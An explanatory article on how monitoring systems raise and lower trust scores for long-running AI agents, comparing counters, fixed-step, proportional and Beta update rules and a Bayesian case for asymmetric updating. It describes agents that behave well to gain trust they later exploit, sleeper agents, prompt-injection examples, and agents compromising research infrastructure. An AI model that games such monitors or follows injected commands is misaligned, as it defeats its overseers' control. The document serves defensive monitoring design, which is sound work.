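# How a monitor's trust in a long-running AI agent should rise and fall

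## What a runtime trust score is and what it controls

A runtime trust score is a number that a monitoring system keeps about an AI agent while the agent is working. An agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and calling other services. The score rises or falls as evidence about those actions comes in. It determines how much the agent may do on its own and how closely anyone checks what it does. Such scores matter most when an agent takes far more actions than people can review.

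Suppose a coding agent works on a company's software for two days and takes 5,000 actions, of which the company's engineers can review only 50. They need a rule for choosing which 50 to review and for deciding what the agent may do in the meantime.

Runs of that length already happen. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that the financial software company Ramp had run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on one machine-learning task. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes coding agents that built a first-person-shooter game by themselves over several days, in more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. In August 2026, Claude agents worked for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says that dozens of agents worked in parallel, and that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of code, the statement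 of the theorem.

The two-day agent is an extreme case in current practice. Agents ordinarily work for much shorter stretches and with more human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, at around 45 seconds. That figure dates from February, and the field changes quickly. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own researchers use agents, reports that people still intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

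### One turn of the loop

Suppose that at action 1,212 the agent deletes a folder of old test files. The monitor is the software or person that observes and judges the agent's actions while the agent runs. With 5,000 actions to check, the routine monitor is almost certainly software, perhaps a second language model that reads each command and some of the preceding context. If the deletion looks wrong, the monitor raises a flag, which is only a report and may be mistaken. The folder may have been clutter that the agent was right to remove. The share of harmless actions that a monitor flags is its false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a faultless agent would still collect about 50 flags in two days, enough to use up all the reviews the engineers have available.

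The system then updates the trust score, its running number for how far to rely on the agent. For example, the flag might lower the score from 0.80 to 0.70, though the calculation varies widely between designs. The new score changes the agent's authority, meaning what it may do without approval. The agent could push code to the live system at 0.80 but has to ask first at 0.70. The score also changes scrutiny, so the system may send more of the agent's actions for an audit, a close and costly check that is more reliable than the routine monitor. The engineers' 50 reviews are audits. The loop repeats with action 1,213 and continues until the session ends. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, lasting until the run ends or is reset.

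Working out which actions belong to one session can be hard. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group its customers' separate requests into sessions, except inside its own product. A trust score that depends on the order of events has to be kept by someone who can see the whole run, which will often be the company operating the agent rather than the company that made the model.

The loop also affects the evidence used to set the score. An agent allowed only to read files has few chances to do harm, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave with more freedom. A low score can also lead to closer scrutiny, which can turn up more flags and keep the score low even if the agent's conduct stays the same.

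The usefulness of authority limits depends on how many of an agent's actions are dangerous. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the two-day agent would take about 40 irreversible actions. The engineers could approve each one beforehand and have ten reviews left for the other 4,960 actions. This estimate is optimistic, because the 0.8 percent figure comes from Claude's own classification of traffic that was mostly low-risk. An agent that works on live databases all day would probably take a larger share of irreversible actions.

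### Whether one number is enough

Some designers use several scores instead of a single number. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, a draft proposal of May 2026 to the internet standards body IETF, keeps five per agent. They measure whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, whether it asks for human help at the right moments, whether it finishes what it starts, how often it has to undo its own decisions, and whether it adapts after a refusal. An agent that always reaches its goal but is badly overconfident needs different handling from one that knows its limits but often has to backtrack, and an average would hide the difference. Separate scores also let an operator write narrow rules, such as allowing only agents with at least 0.75 for judgement to suspend a customer's booking. Sato's scores build up across many sessions, over weeks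 or months, so they could set the two-day agent's starting value but would do little to steer the agent at action 1,212.

Another objection to a single score is that good marks in one area can offset bad marks in another. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) compared a score with a set of gates, hard conditions that an action must each meet whatever the agent's record, on 174 constructed failures and controls from agentic coding. At the example weights and threshold, the score rule let through 56 of the 63 cases that it should have blocked and all 24 that it should have sent to a person. With its settings tuned in hindsight, however, the score rule matched the gates in every case. On 124 further cases, which a model from another vendor wrote blind, the gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 failures because neither had a detector for them.

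The experiment shows that a designer can choose bad settings for a trust score, especially before the first failure, when there are no mistakes to learn from. It does not show that using a score is itself a mistake. Adding a few fixed limits, such as denying the agent access to payroll whatever its record, seems an easy precaution. Neither the score nor the limits help with misbehaviour that the monitor cannot see.

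### Four things that "trust" can mean

Much confusion in this area comes from using "trust" to mean four different things. The first is the agent's actual reliability, or how likely it is to act as its operator would want, which nobody observes directly. The second is the monitor's estimate of that reliability, which is the trust score. The third is the authority the agent receives. The fourth is a human user's confidence in the agent, which may depend as much on a pleasant week of working together as on the agent's record.

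The monitor's estimate of an agent's reliability often differs from the agent's real reliability. A false alarm, for example, lowers the estimate without changing the real reliability. Sato begins by objecting that an agent's authority doesn't reflect its record. An agent with 200 good sessions holds the same credential as one that went into service yesterday, because the operator fixed the credential at the outset and nothing has changed it since.

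Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, separate the estimate of trust from the authority an agent receives. They score trust, the stability of the agent's operation and the risk of the situation from 0 to 1. The agent's readiness is 0.5 times trust, plus 0.3 times stability, minus 0.2 times risk. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. An agent with trust 0.70, stability 0.75 and risk 0.20 has a readiness of 0.535, which gives it level 3 authority. If trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70, readiness falls to 0.24 and the agent drops to level 1.

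Shihab and colleagues took the weights and cut-offs from earlier work without calibrating them, and tested the policy only on simulated data. With these settings, even a perfect agent in a situation with no risk has a readiness of 0.80. Promotion to level 5, the top level, requires 0.85, so no agent can be promoted to it. A better estimate would not fix this, because the fault is in how the policy turns the estimate into authority.

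User confidence is harder to measure because researchers can only count behaviour. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Both increases fit Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching for problems, so the higher rate of automatic approval shouldn't be read as trust alone.

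*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) also measures trust by behaviour, using how much an AI agent cuts back on checks that use resources once its AI teammate has a good record. The more capable models checked a proven partner roughly 60 to 85 percent less than the same model without memory did, while smaller models hardly adjusted. This measure does not show whether the partner deserved the trust.

### Three kinds of agent behind the same score

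The kind of agent being monitored is unknown, and the same clean record implies different things for different kinds.

An honest but fallible agent tries to do the job and sometimes fails. Its past performance is a fair guide to its future performance, though its reliability can decline over a long run without any ill intent. Anthropic reports that in the early attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A monitor would have been right to lower their trust score at that point, and to raise it after the team moved the agents to a platform that kept track of the plan for them.

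A hijacked agent starts out honest, then changes partway through because of text it reads. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can plant commands in material that the agent was only supposed to consult. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a page of product reviews containing a hidden order to call a payment tool and tip the page's creator. In another of the paper's examples, an email that the agent retrieves contains a request to delete a project folder. For the two-day coding agent, the planted text might be in the documentation of a package it downloads at action 3,000. Even though the 2,999 actions before that were genuinely good, they are no evidence about action 3,001.

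An agent that is adversarial from the start has aims that conflict with its operator's, and may know or guess that a monitor is scoring it. It can then behave well to gain trust that it plans to exploit later. Sato's proposal computes scores only from a tamper-evident log, so an agent can raise its score only by behaving well. This stops an agent from forging a good record but doesn't stop it from earning one as part of this strategy.

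How often such agents occur is unknown, but some agents have already acted against their operator's interests. OpenAI shut down part of its training systems on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Whether those agents were adversarial from the start, or were capable agents that went too far in pursuit of a result, depends partly on definitions. For a trust score, the important distinction is whether the agent adjusts its conduct to the score.

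### Where the ideas come from

The ideas behind runtime trust scores come from outside AI. Online marketplaces have used reputation scores since the 1990s to help strangers trade, and they soon encountered sellers who built a good reputation on small sales and then used it to cheat on a large one. Intrusion detection, which monitors networks and machines for signs of a break-in, contributed the idea of an alarm on unusual behaviour, along with long experience of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues explicitly borrow from this field. They want AI applications to have the kind of continuous monitoring and incident response that companies already use on their computers. The economics of inspection studies tax offices and arms inspectors, who can visit only a few sites and must choose them knowing that the people they inspect are also choosing how to act.

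The analogies are limited. A seller with a ruined reputation loses future income, but it is much less clear what an agent loses when its score falls, beyond the authority it needed for whatever it was trying to do.

### The asymmetry claim

Most designs in this family let trust fall fast and recover slowly. They are based on the claim that the penalty (the amount by which one flag lowers the trust score) should be larger than the recovery rate (the amount by which one unflagged action raises it). The score changes according to what the monitor reports, so a flag on a harmless action lowers it as much as a flag on a harmful one, and a harmful action that the monitor misses raises it.

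Several asymmetries in how trust changes are easy to confuse, though a system could have any one of them without the others. Shihab and colleagues apply theirs to the agent's authority level. One sharp drop in readiness lowers the level at once, while raising it by one takes three good readings in a row. The readiness score itself rises as freely as it falls. Sato's asymmetry concerns who decides, since operators may make cuts automatic but a person must approve every increase. *Trust Between AI Agents* compares two kinds of rise and reports that trust returned more slowly after a failure than it had first formed.

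The claim also leaves open the size of the gap, and nearly everything practical depends on it. With a penalty of 0.02 and a recovery rate of 0.01, the two-day agent recovers from a flag in two clean actions, which take a little over a minute. With a penalty of 0.5 and a recovery rate of 0.0001, it needs 5,000 clean actions, the whole session. Both settings satisfy the claim. The harsher one comes close to dismissing an agent over a single flag, and at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an agent that has done nothing wrong will more likely than not be flagged within the first hour.

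## Rules for raising and lowering the score

The penalties of 0.02 and 0.5 in those examples come from a rule that adds and subtracts fixed amounts. Other systems count flags, multiply the score by a fraction, or keep separate totals of good and bad conduct. The choice of rule matters as much as the settings. One flag can lower an agent's score by almost a third under one rule and by 1 percent under another.

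### Counting blocked actions

The simplest rule replaces the score with a count of blocked actions, and the system hands control to a person when the count reaches a limit. Claude Code does this in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode pauses once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Users cannot change either limit. Auto mode became the default on four subscription plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so this rule probably applies to more agent sessions than any other described here.

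The rule needs two counters, one for the current streak of blocks and one for the total. A block adds one to both. An allowed action resets the streak to zero, according to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, but doesn't change the total. The total resets only after it causes a pause itself. If an agent's actions repeat the pattern blocked, blocked, allowed, the streak never reaches three, but the total reaches 20 at the 29th action.

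Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the counter as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. The counter also makes false alarms tolerable, because a single mistaken block makes the agent retry instead of ending the session. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. If all 5,000 actions of the two-day agent went to the classifier, that rate would produce about 20 false blocks, enough to reach the limit on total blocks once. The real number would be lower, because many actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier.

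False blocks tend to come in clusters, so three in a row are more likely than they would be if each block were independent. In that case, a false-block rate of 0.4 percent would make the odds about 1 in 3,000 over the whole run. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. An agent that keeps trying to upload a file to a legitimate but unfamiliar server could be blocked three times in a minute.

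Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar counter, but it uses a moving window instead of a total for the session. According to OpenAI, it interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The window measures how often denials happen, so it doesn't penalise a harmless agent merely for working a long time, as Claude Code's growing total can. But it also lets some persistent agents continue. If every sixth review ends in a denial, the window never contains more than nine denials and Codex doesn't interrupt the agent, whereas Claude Code would pause it after 120 reviews.

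A limit is only useful if reaching it has consequences. In Claude Code, auto mode switches back on once the user approves a single action. When a run has no way to ask anyone, Anthropic originally ended the process at the limit. Now Claude skips the blocked action and keeps working, so an agent running unattended for two days would lose only the blocked actions. OpenAI does stop a run after repeated denials, to make Codex less likely to try to game the reviewer.

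### Adding and subtracting fixed amounts

A score can give more credit for good conduct than a counter, which gives little. The simplest rule adds a fixed amount a for each clean action and subtracts a fixed amount b for each flag, so t' = t + a or t' = t − b, with t kept between 0 and 1. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust* documents a commercial product for governing agents, in which every agent starts at 0.5, gains 0.01 for each success and loses 0.05 for each violation. A new agent that commits one violation drops to 0.45 and needs five successes to return to 0.5.

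The arithmetic doesn't support Nomotic's claim that this ratio of five to one prevents "trust farming", in which an agent rushes through harmless actions to earn credit for a harmful one. A new agent needs only 21 successes to pass 0.7, the level at which the system starts to settle borderline cases in the agent's favour. The two-day agent acts about every 35 seconds, so it would reach that level in about twelve minutes. Nomotic also defends the ratio by arguing that one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successful actions prevent, but taken literally, that would justify a ratio above fifty.

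More seriously, fixed steps create a tipping point. If a share f of an agent's actions draw a penalty, its score changes by an average of 0.01(1 − f) − 0.05f per action, which is zero when f is 1/6. The score climbs to the top of the scale if the agent breaks the rules less often than that, and sinks to the bottom if it breaks them more often. An agent that commits a violation in every tenth action gains 0.04 per ten actions, reaches the top within about 125 actions, and then moves between 0.95 and 1. Its score looks much like that of an agent with one violation in a thousand actions. The basic rule would miss such cases, though Nomotic has further penalties, such as deductions when an agent drifts from its usual behaviour, that would catch some of them.

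### Moving in proportion to the score

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes the size of each change in the score depend on the current score. Its system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its tools and issues a short-lived permit for each call that its policy allows. A normal outcome raises the score t to t + r(1 − t), which closes a fraction r of the gap between the score and 1. An anomaly lowers it to t(1 − d), which removes a fraction d of the score. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, with r = 0.01 and d = 0.3.

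Three anomalies in a row therefore lower the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to write after the second. The third takes the score below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all the agent's permits and puts it in a sandbox, cut off from its tools.

The score recovers slowly. From 0.56, an agent needs 79 normal actions to reach 0.8 again, or about 45 minutes for the two-day agent. In the example policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, which is also its starting score, so a single anomaly stops all payments for 79 actions. AgentCap also counts its own refusals as anomalies, on the reasoning that they will expose an agent that is probing the policy for gaps. But the bank policy requires an agent to check the balance before it pays, so an honest agent that tries to pay first is refused and loses as much of its score as one that was probing.

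The proportional rule has no tipping point. If a share f of outcomes are anomalies, and the sandbox doesn't step in, the score settles on average at r(1 − f) / (r(1 − f) + df). With AgentCap's defaults, that is 0.97 for an agent with one anomaly in a thousand actions, 0.77 for one in a hundred and 0.23 for one in ten. The proportional rule can therefore give different scores to agents that all end up near the top under Nomotic's rule.

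Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the rule by changing one setting at a time and counting the anomalies it took to reach the sandbox. Across 23 configurations, the number ranged from one to ten. It took ten anomalies at d = 0.1, three at the default of 0.3, and one at 0.7. Raising the initial score from 0.8 to 1 added one more anomaly. Changing the recovery rate had no effect, as it took three anomalies at each of the four values they tried, from 0.005 to 0.05.

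The recovery rate may still matter. The anomalies in the test apparently came one straight after another, so trust had no chance to recover. All 23 results can be calculated without running an agent, by multiplying the initial score by (1 − d) until it drops below the sandbox threshold.

The recovery rate matters a great deal when an agent does normal work between anomalies. At the default rate, an agent that takes 21 normal actions between anomalies never has its score fall below 0.3. It loses its write permission but stays out of the sandbox. At a recovery rate of 0.05, four normal actions between anomalies are enough, and at 0.005 it takes 41. Under Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own formula, repeated anomalous behaviour therefore triggers containment only if the anomalies come close enough together, although they say that it always does.

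The test also provides little evidence of how a harmless agent would fare over thousands of actions with occasional refusals. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which AgentCap authorised every time.

On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with 949 attack cases, AgentCap as a whole cut the share of successful attacks from 33 percent to zero for agents running on GPT-5.4, and from 46 to 5 percent for GPT-4o. The trust score may have contributed very little to this. AgentCap also checks whether a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a source that the policy trusts, and that check alone would stop many injected commands. The researchers built five scenarios to isolate AgentCap's mechanisms, which cover several others but not the trust score.

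### Keeping totals of good and bad conduct

The Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002 for online markets, treats trust as the estimated probability of good conduct. It keeps two totals, α for good conduct and β for bad. Both start at 1, and the score is α / (α + β), so a newcomer scores 0.5. Three good acts raise the score to 4/5, or 0.8, and one bad act then lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67.

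The name comes from the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the agent's reliability is, given the two totals. The score is the mean of that distribution. If the agent has the same unknown chance of behaving well at every action, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the score is exactly the probability that the next action will be good. Scores from the other rules, such as a 0.7 in Nomotic's system, can't be read as probabilities.

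*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to guard teams of AI agents against a "sleeper agent", a member that behaves well until a trigger turns it malicious. A good outcome adds ω to α, and a bad outcome adds ω × Ψ to β. The weight ω is higher for more critical tasks. The penalty factor Ψ is much larger than 1, so trust falls faster than it rises.

With ω at 1 and a penalty factor of 10, an agent with three good acts and one bad act scores 4/15, or 0.27, compared with 0.67 under the plain Beta rule. DynaTrust isolates an agent whose score falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a fresh copy, so it would already have replaced this agent. The factor of 10 is only an illustration, since Li and colleagues do not report the value they used.

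Because the penalty factor counts each bad act as ten, the score is no longer a probability. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time ends up with a score of about 0.91. This does no harm if everyone treats the score as a control setting, but an operator who reads 0.91 as a forecast will expect about nine times as many failures as actually occur.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents built with four frameworks and five language models. They mixed ordinary programming problems with harmful requests at a ratio of five to one, and set some of the agents to turn malicious whenever a trigger appeared. DynaTrust blocked 92.4 percent of attacks on average, compared with 48.7 percent for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each exchange separately.

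Li and colleagues also tried a zero-tolerance rule that isolates an agent the first time it fails a check. It blocked 94.8 percent of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust, but wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2 percent for DynaTrust. The teams completed 66.5 percent of their ordinary tasks under zero tolerance, 84.9 percent under DynaTrust and 85.4 percent with no defence. This is decent evidence for judging an agent on its record instead of reacting to a single event. The comparison with AgentShield is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues don't report AgentShield's false positive rate, so some of DynaTrust's lead could come from flagging more readily.

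The trust score is also only one part of DynaTrust. A small language model screens each message first, and a jury of other agents votes on the doubtful ones. When Li and colleagues removed only the trust updates, the share of attacks blocked fell by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the framework and model, and the false positive rate rose by roughly 2 to 8 points. The system still blocked at least 75 percent of attacks. The comparison doesn't show whether heavier penalties help, because it removed the whole trust mechanism. To test that, they would have had to keep the mechanism and remove only the asymmetry by setting the penalty factor to 1.

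In one longer example, an agent mixed attacks with ordinary work over many turns. Its trust score fell sharply at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. DynaTrust isolated the agent only at turn 69, when the score had dropped to 0.226. Li and colleagues present this tolerance as a strength because the team doesn't lose a member over a single odd result, but it also leaves a malicious agent in place for a long time.

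### Credit that a long record stores up

Even with a penalty factor, the Beta method lowers an agent's score less for a violation when the agent has a long history of good acts. With a factor of 10 again, an agent with 50 good acts has totals of 51 good and 1 bad. A violation raises the bad total to 11, and the score falls from 0.98 to 51/62, or about 0.82. After 1,000 good acts, the same violation lowers the score from 0.999 to 1,001/1,012, or about 0.99. The second drop is only about a sixteenth as large as the first.

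The table compares the rules on this point, using Nomotic's settings for fixed steps and AgentCap's defaults for the proportional rule.

| Rule | One flag after 50 clean actions | One flag after 1,000 clean actions | Flags in a row to fall below 0.3, after 50 clean actions | The same, after 1,000 clean actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps (+0.01, −0.05) | 1.00 to 0.95 | 1.00 to 0.95 | 15 | 15 |
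| Proportional (r = 0.01, d = 0.3) | 0.88 to 0.62 | 1.00 to 0.70 | 4 | 4 |
| Beta totals, no penalty factor | 0.98 to 0.96 | 0.999 to 0.998 | 119 | 2,335 |
| Beta totals, penalty factor 10 | 0.98 to 0.82 | 0.999 to 0.989 | 12 | 234 |

Fixed and proportional rules limit how much credit an agent can build up, because the score cannot go above 1 and nothing else carries over. The Beta totals have no upper limit, so after 1,000 good acts an agent could commit 233 violations in a row and still have a score above 0.3.

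Whether this is a fault depends on the agent. If its reliability never changes, one failure in 1,001 actions is an excellent record and a score of 0.99 is about right. But if the agent is hijacked partway through, the Beta formula's assumption that the chance of good behaviour stays constant no longer holds, and the agent's earlier good actions keep its score high after it has stopped being trustworthy.

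A bigger penalty factor is a poor solution because it punishes agents with short records too harshly. For one violation to take an agent with 1,000 good acts below 0.3, the factor would have to be about 2,335. With that factor, a single false alarm would drop an agent with 50 good acts to 0.02. A designer can instead multiply old evidence by a forgetting factor at each step, so that it fades, or ignore evidence past a certain age.

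*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a level that determines which information it may see and act on. The system uses the Beta score only for promotions, and an agent needs a score above 0.98 over its most recent 100 operations to rise one level. After a violation, the agent's level drops immediately to just below that of the information it mishandled, however good its record.

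If every operation counts equally, 100 clean operations give a score of 101/102, or 0.990, and the agent qualifies. With one violation among the 100, the score is 100/102, or 0.9804, and the agent still just qualifies, but with two it does not. An agent could therefore lose a level for a violation and immediately be eligible to regain it, which is very unlikely to be intended.

SAFEFLOW gives more weight to operations on sensitive information, whether they go well or badly, which may make the rule workable. A violation involving secrets can then outweigh many clean but trivial operations. Low weights can also stop an agent from earning access to secrets by reading public web pages. If each operation has a weight below 0.48, even 100 clean ones in a row cannot raise the score above 0.98. All of this depends on two constants in the weighting formula, for which SAFEFLOW gives no values.

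### From a score to permissions

Most of these systems use thresholds to turn a score into permissions. AgentCap sets a minimum score for each permission, such as 0.8 for sending money. It also has two general thresholds. An agent loses its sensitive permissions below the first and all its permissions below the second. The agent governance toolkit from Microsoft (2026) scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and sorts them into five tiers. In its example settings, it issues warnings below 500 and revokes an agent's credentials below 300. In Nomotic's system, an agent below 0.3 needs human approval for everything it does.

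Together with DynaTrust, that makes four systems whose lowest threshold is 0.3 or its equivalent. Despite this agreement, the same threshold can be much harder to reach under one update rule than another. For an agent with 1,000 clean actions, it takes four flags to bring the score down to 0.3 under AgentCap's defaults, and 234 under Beta totals with a penalty factor of 10. An operator therefore gains little by borrowing a threshold from another system without its update rule.

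Sharp thresholds also make permissions unstable when an agent's score hovers near them. An AgentCap agent may send money at 0.80 but not at 0.79, so small changes in its score can repeatedly grant and revoke that permission. The usual remedy is to make the system slower to respond to score changes. Shihab and colleagues, for example, require three good readings before a promotion.

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) also includes delays before trust is lowered. The paper, from the telecoms company Ericsson, proposes a standard for the tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks. Each tool has a score from 0 to 100 and is in one of several states, including trusted, monitored, restricted and revoked. A trusted tool can move down only one state at a time. In the paper's illustrative settings, it spends at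 least 24 hours under monitoring before the system can restrict it, and at least four more under restriction before the system can revoke its access. An operator must approve a move up from restricted to monitored.

The delays keep a tool from losing its access over a brief disturbance, for instance during planned maintenance, but they also protect a tool that has really gone wrong. If its score drops from 80 to 20, it passes every threshold at once but moves only from trusted to monitored, where it can keep changing the network for another day. That may be acceptable for a tool that stays in service for years and that engineers watch, but for the two-day agent it is half the session.

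### How much evidence lies behind a score

Two agents can have the same Beta score with very different histories. An agent with 8 good acts and no bad ones scores 0.9 (9/10), as does an agent with 899 good acts and 99 bad ones (900/1,000). The first agent could be nearly perfect or quite poor, and there is still a 13 percent chance that its true reliability is below 0.8. For the second agent, that chance is practically zero. It fails about one time in ten, and the operator only has to decide whether that is good enough.

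When a newcomer and a veteran agent both score 0.9, the difference in their track records may not matter for a single decision, because an action by either has the same 10 percent chance of going wrong. But it matters a great deal for what the monitor should do next. An audit could change the newcomer's score substantially, while an audit of the veteran would mostly confirm the existing record. If the system passes on only the 0.9, whoever assigns the audits cannot tell the two agents apart.

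Fixed and proportional rules don't keep this information in the first place. In AgentCap, an agent that has just started has a score of 0.8, and an agent that has had an anomaly and then completed 79 normal actions has almost the same score. The score alone doesn't show which agent has a mixed record and which has none. Nomotic therefore stores each agent's count of successes and violations alongside its score. It also tracks whether the score is rising or falling, so an agent at 0.6 whose score has been falling for 50 actions gets closer scrutiny than one that is steady at 0.55.

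## Why trust should fall faster than it rises

Li and colleagues justify DynaTrust's heavier penalties with a claim about how trust behaves. They say that trust, by its fundamental nature, builds up gradually and can degrade rapidly. There are three other reasons to make trust fall faster than it rises. Good conduct is easy to imitate, trusting a bad agent can do more harm than restricting a good one, and the threat of a steep fall may deter an agent from misbehaving. These four reasons don't all support the same design.

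### Good conduct is easy to imitate

A compromised agent, whether hijacked or adversarial from the start, mostly reads files, runs tests and writes code as an honest one does, because it has to do the job or at least appear to. An honest agent seldom does anything that looks seriously wrong. If both premises hold, an unflagged action is about equally likely from either agent, so it is only weak evidence of honesty. A flagged action is much more likely to come from a compromised agent, so it is strong evidence of compromise.

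Psychologists explain people's judgements of character in much the same way. The usual account, given in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), is that bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reports a further suggestion, that a helpful act can be manipulative.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the argument into numbers. It is easiest to use with odds, here the probability that the agent is compromised divided by the probability that it is honest:

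new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if compromised ÷ chance of the evidence if honest)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each action moves the log-odds up or down by a fixed amount. If the monitor flags a share h of an honest agent's actions and a share c of a compromised agent's, then:

- a flag adds ln(c / h)
- an unflagged action subtracts ln((1 − h) / (1 − c))

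Suppose the monitor flags 1 percent of an honest agent's actions and 20 percent of a compromised agent's. A flag then adds ln 20, or 3.00, to the log-odds that the agent is compromised, and an unflagged action subtracts ln(0.99 / 0.80), or 0.213. It therefore takes about 14 unflagged actions to cancel one flag.

The monitor starts from the base rate, which is how common real misbehaviour is before any flags. If one session in 1,000 involves a compromised agent, a flag on the first action raises the probability that the agent is compromised from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. Fourteen unflagged actions, or about eight minutes of the two-day agent's work, bring it back to 0.1 percent.

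Now suppose the compromised agent is careful, and the monitor flags only 2 percent of its actions. A flag adds ln 2, or 0.69, and raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But an unflagged action now subtracts only 0.010, because the two agents look so alike. It takes about 68 unflagged actions, or 40 minutes, to cancel the flag. Although the careful agent's flag is weaker evidence, trust should take almost five times as many actions to recover from it.

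| Share of compromised agent's actions flagged | Effect of a flag | Effect of an unflagged action | Unflagged actions to cancel one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.00 | −0.213 | 14 |
| 5% | +1.61 | −0.041 | 39 |
| 2% | +0.69 | −0.010 | 68 |

All rows assume that the monitor flags 1 percent of an honest agent's actions. At that false alarm rate, the last column cannot exceed 99, however careful the compromised agent is.

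So correct updating is already asymmetric, even if nobody decides to be strict. But the asymmetry comes from the monitor's error rates and can reverse. A flag outweighs an unflagged action only if h and c add up to less than 100 percent, which is true of almost any routine monitor but may not be true of a thorough audit. Suppose an audit of a whole session fails 99 percent of compromised agents and 5 percent of honest ones. Failing it adds 2.99 to the log-odds that the agent is compromised and passing it subtracts 4.55, so a pass should raise trust more than a failure lowers it.

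Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, found a similar reversal in how people judge one another. People gave more weight to bad acts when judging someone's morality and to good acts when judging their ability. In both cases, they gave more weight to the kind of behaviour they thought was rarer.

The weakest premise is that honest agents seldom do wrong, because how often they do depends on how serious the wrong is. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, participants thought a sincere person might cover for somebody, but were less likely to expect an insincere person to tell the truth. These are expectations, not records of conduct, but the same distinction applies to agents. Many honest coding agents will skip a test, but very few will copy the company's passwords to an outside server. A monitor that flags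 both in the same way is applying one likelihood ratio to two very different pieces of evidence.

The calculation also assumes that every unflagged action was a new chance to catch the agent. Fourteen file reads in a row are not 14 separate chances, so they should restore much less trust than 14 actions in which a compromised agent would have had something to gain. The log-odds, like the Beta totals, also let trust accumulate without limit. At the 20 percent rate, 1,000 unflagged actions outweigh 71 flags, which makes no sense if someone could have hijacked the agent a minute ago.

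### Counting the same flag twice

If Bayes' rule already makes a flag count as much as 14 unflagged actions, a designer who also multiplies the flag's weight by a penalty factor seems to be using the same evidence twice. This can severely penalize an honest agent. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an honest agent gets one flag for every 99 unflagged actions. Without the penalty factor, and using the 20 percent flag rate for compromised agents, those 99 actions subtract 21.1 from the log-odds of compromise and the flag adds 3.0, so the monitor correctly grows more confident that the agent is honest.

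With a penalty factor of 10, the flag adds 30 and outweighs the 99 unflagged actions. Starting from a base rate of one in 1,000, the monitor would put the probability of compromise at 88 percent after the first hundred actions, even though this record is ordinary for a faultless agent. By the end of the two days, the monitor would be practically certain that the agent was compromised. Any factor above 7 eventually has the same result. If the designer is worried about the careful agent and uses the 2 percent figure, the limit drops to about 1.45, which leaves almost no room for a penalty.

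The objection applies to Beta scores too, although they estimate how often an agent behaves well instead of whether it is compromised. An agent with totals of 9 good and 1 bad has a score of 0.90. One more good act raises it to 0.91, and one more bad act lowers it to 0.82, a change nine times as large. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) shows that if successes and failures carry equal weight, a failure moves the score more whenever the good total is larger than the bad one. DynaTrust adds its penalty factor on top of this. With a factor of 10, the bad act would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.45, about fifty times the change from a good act.

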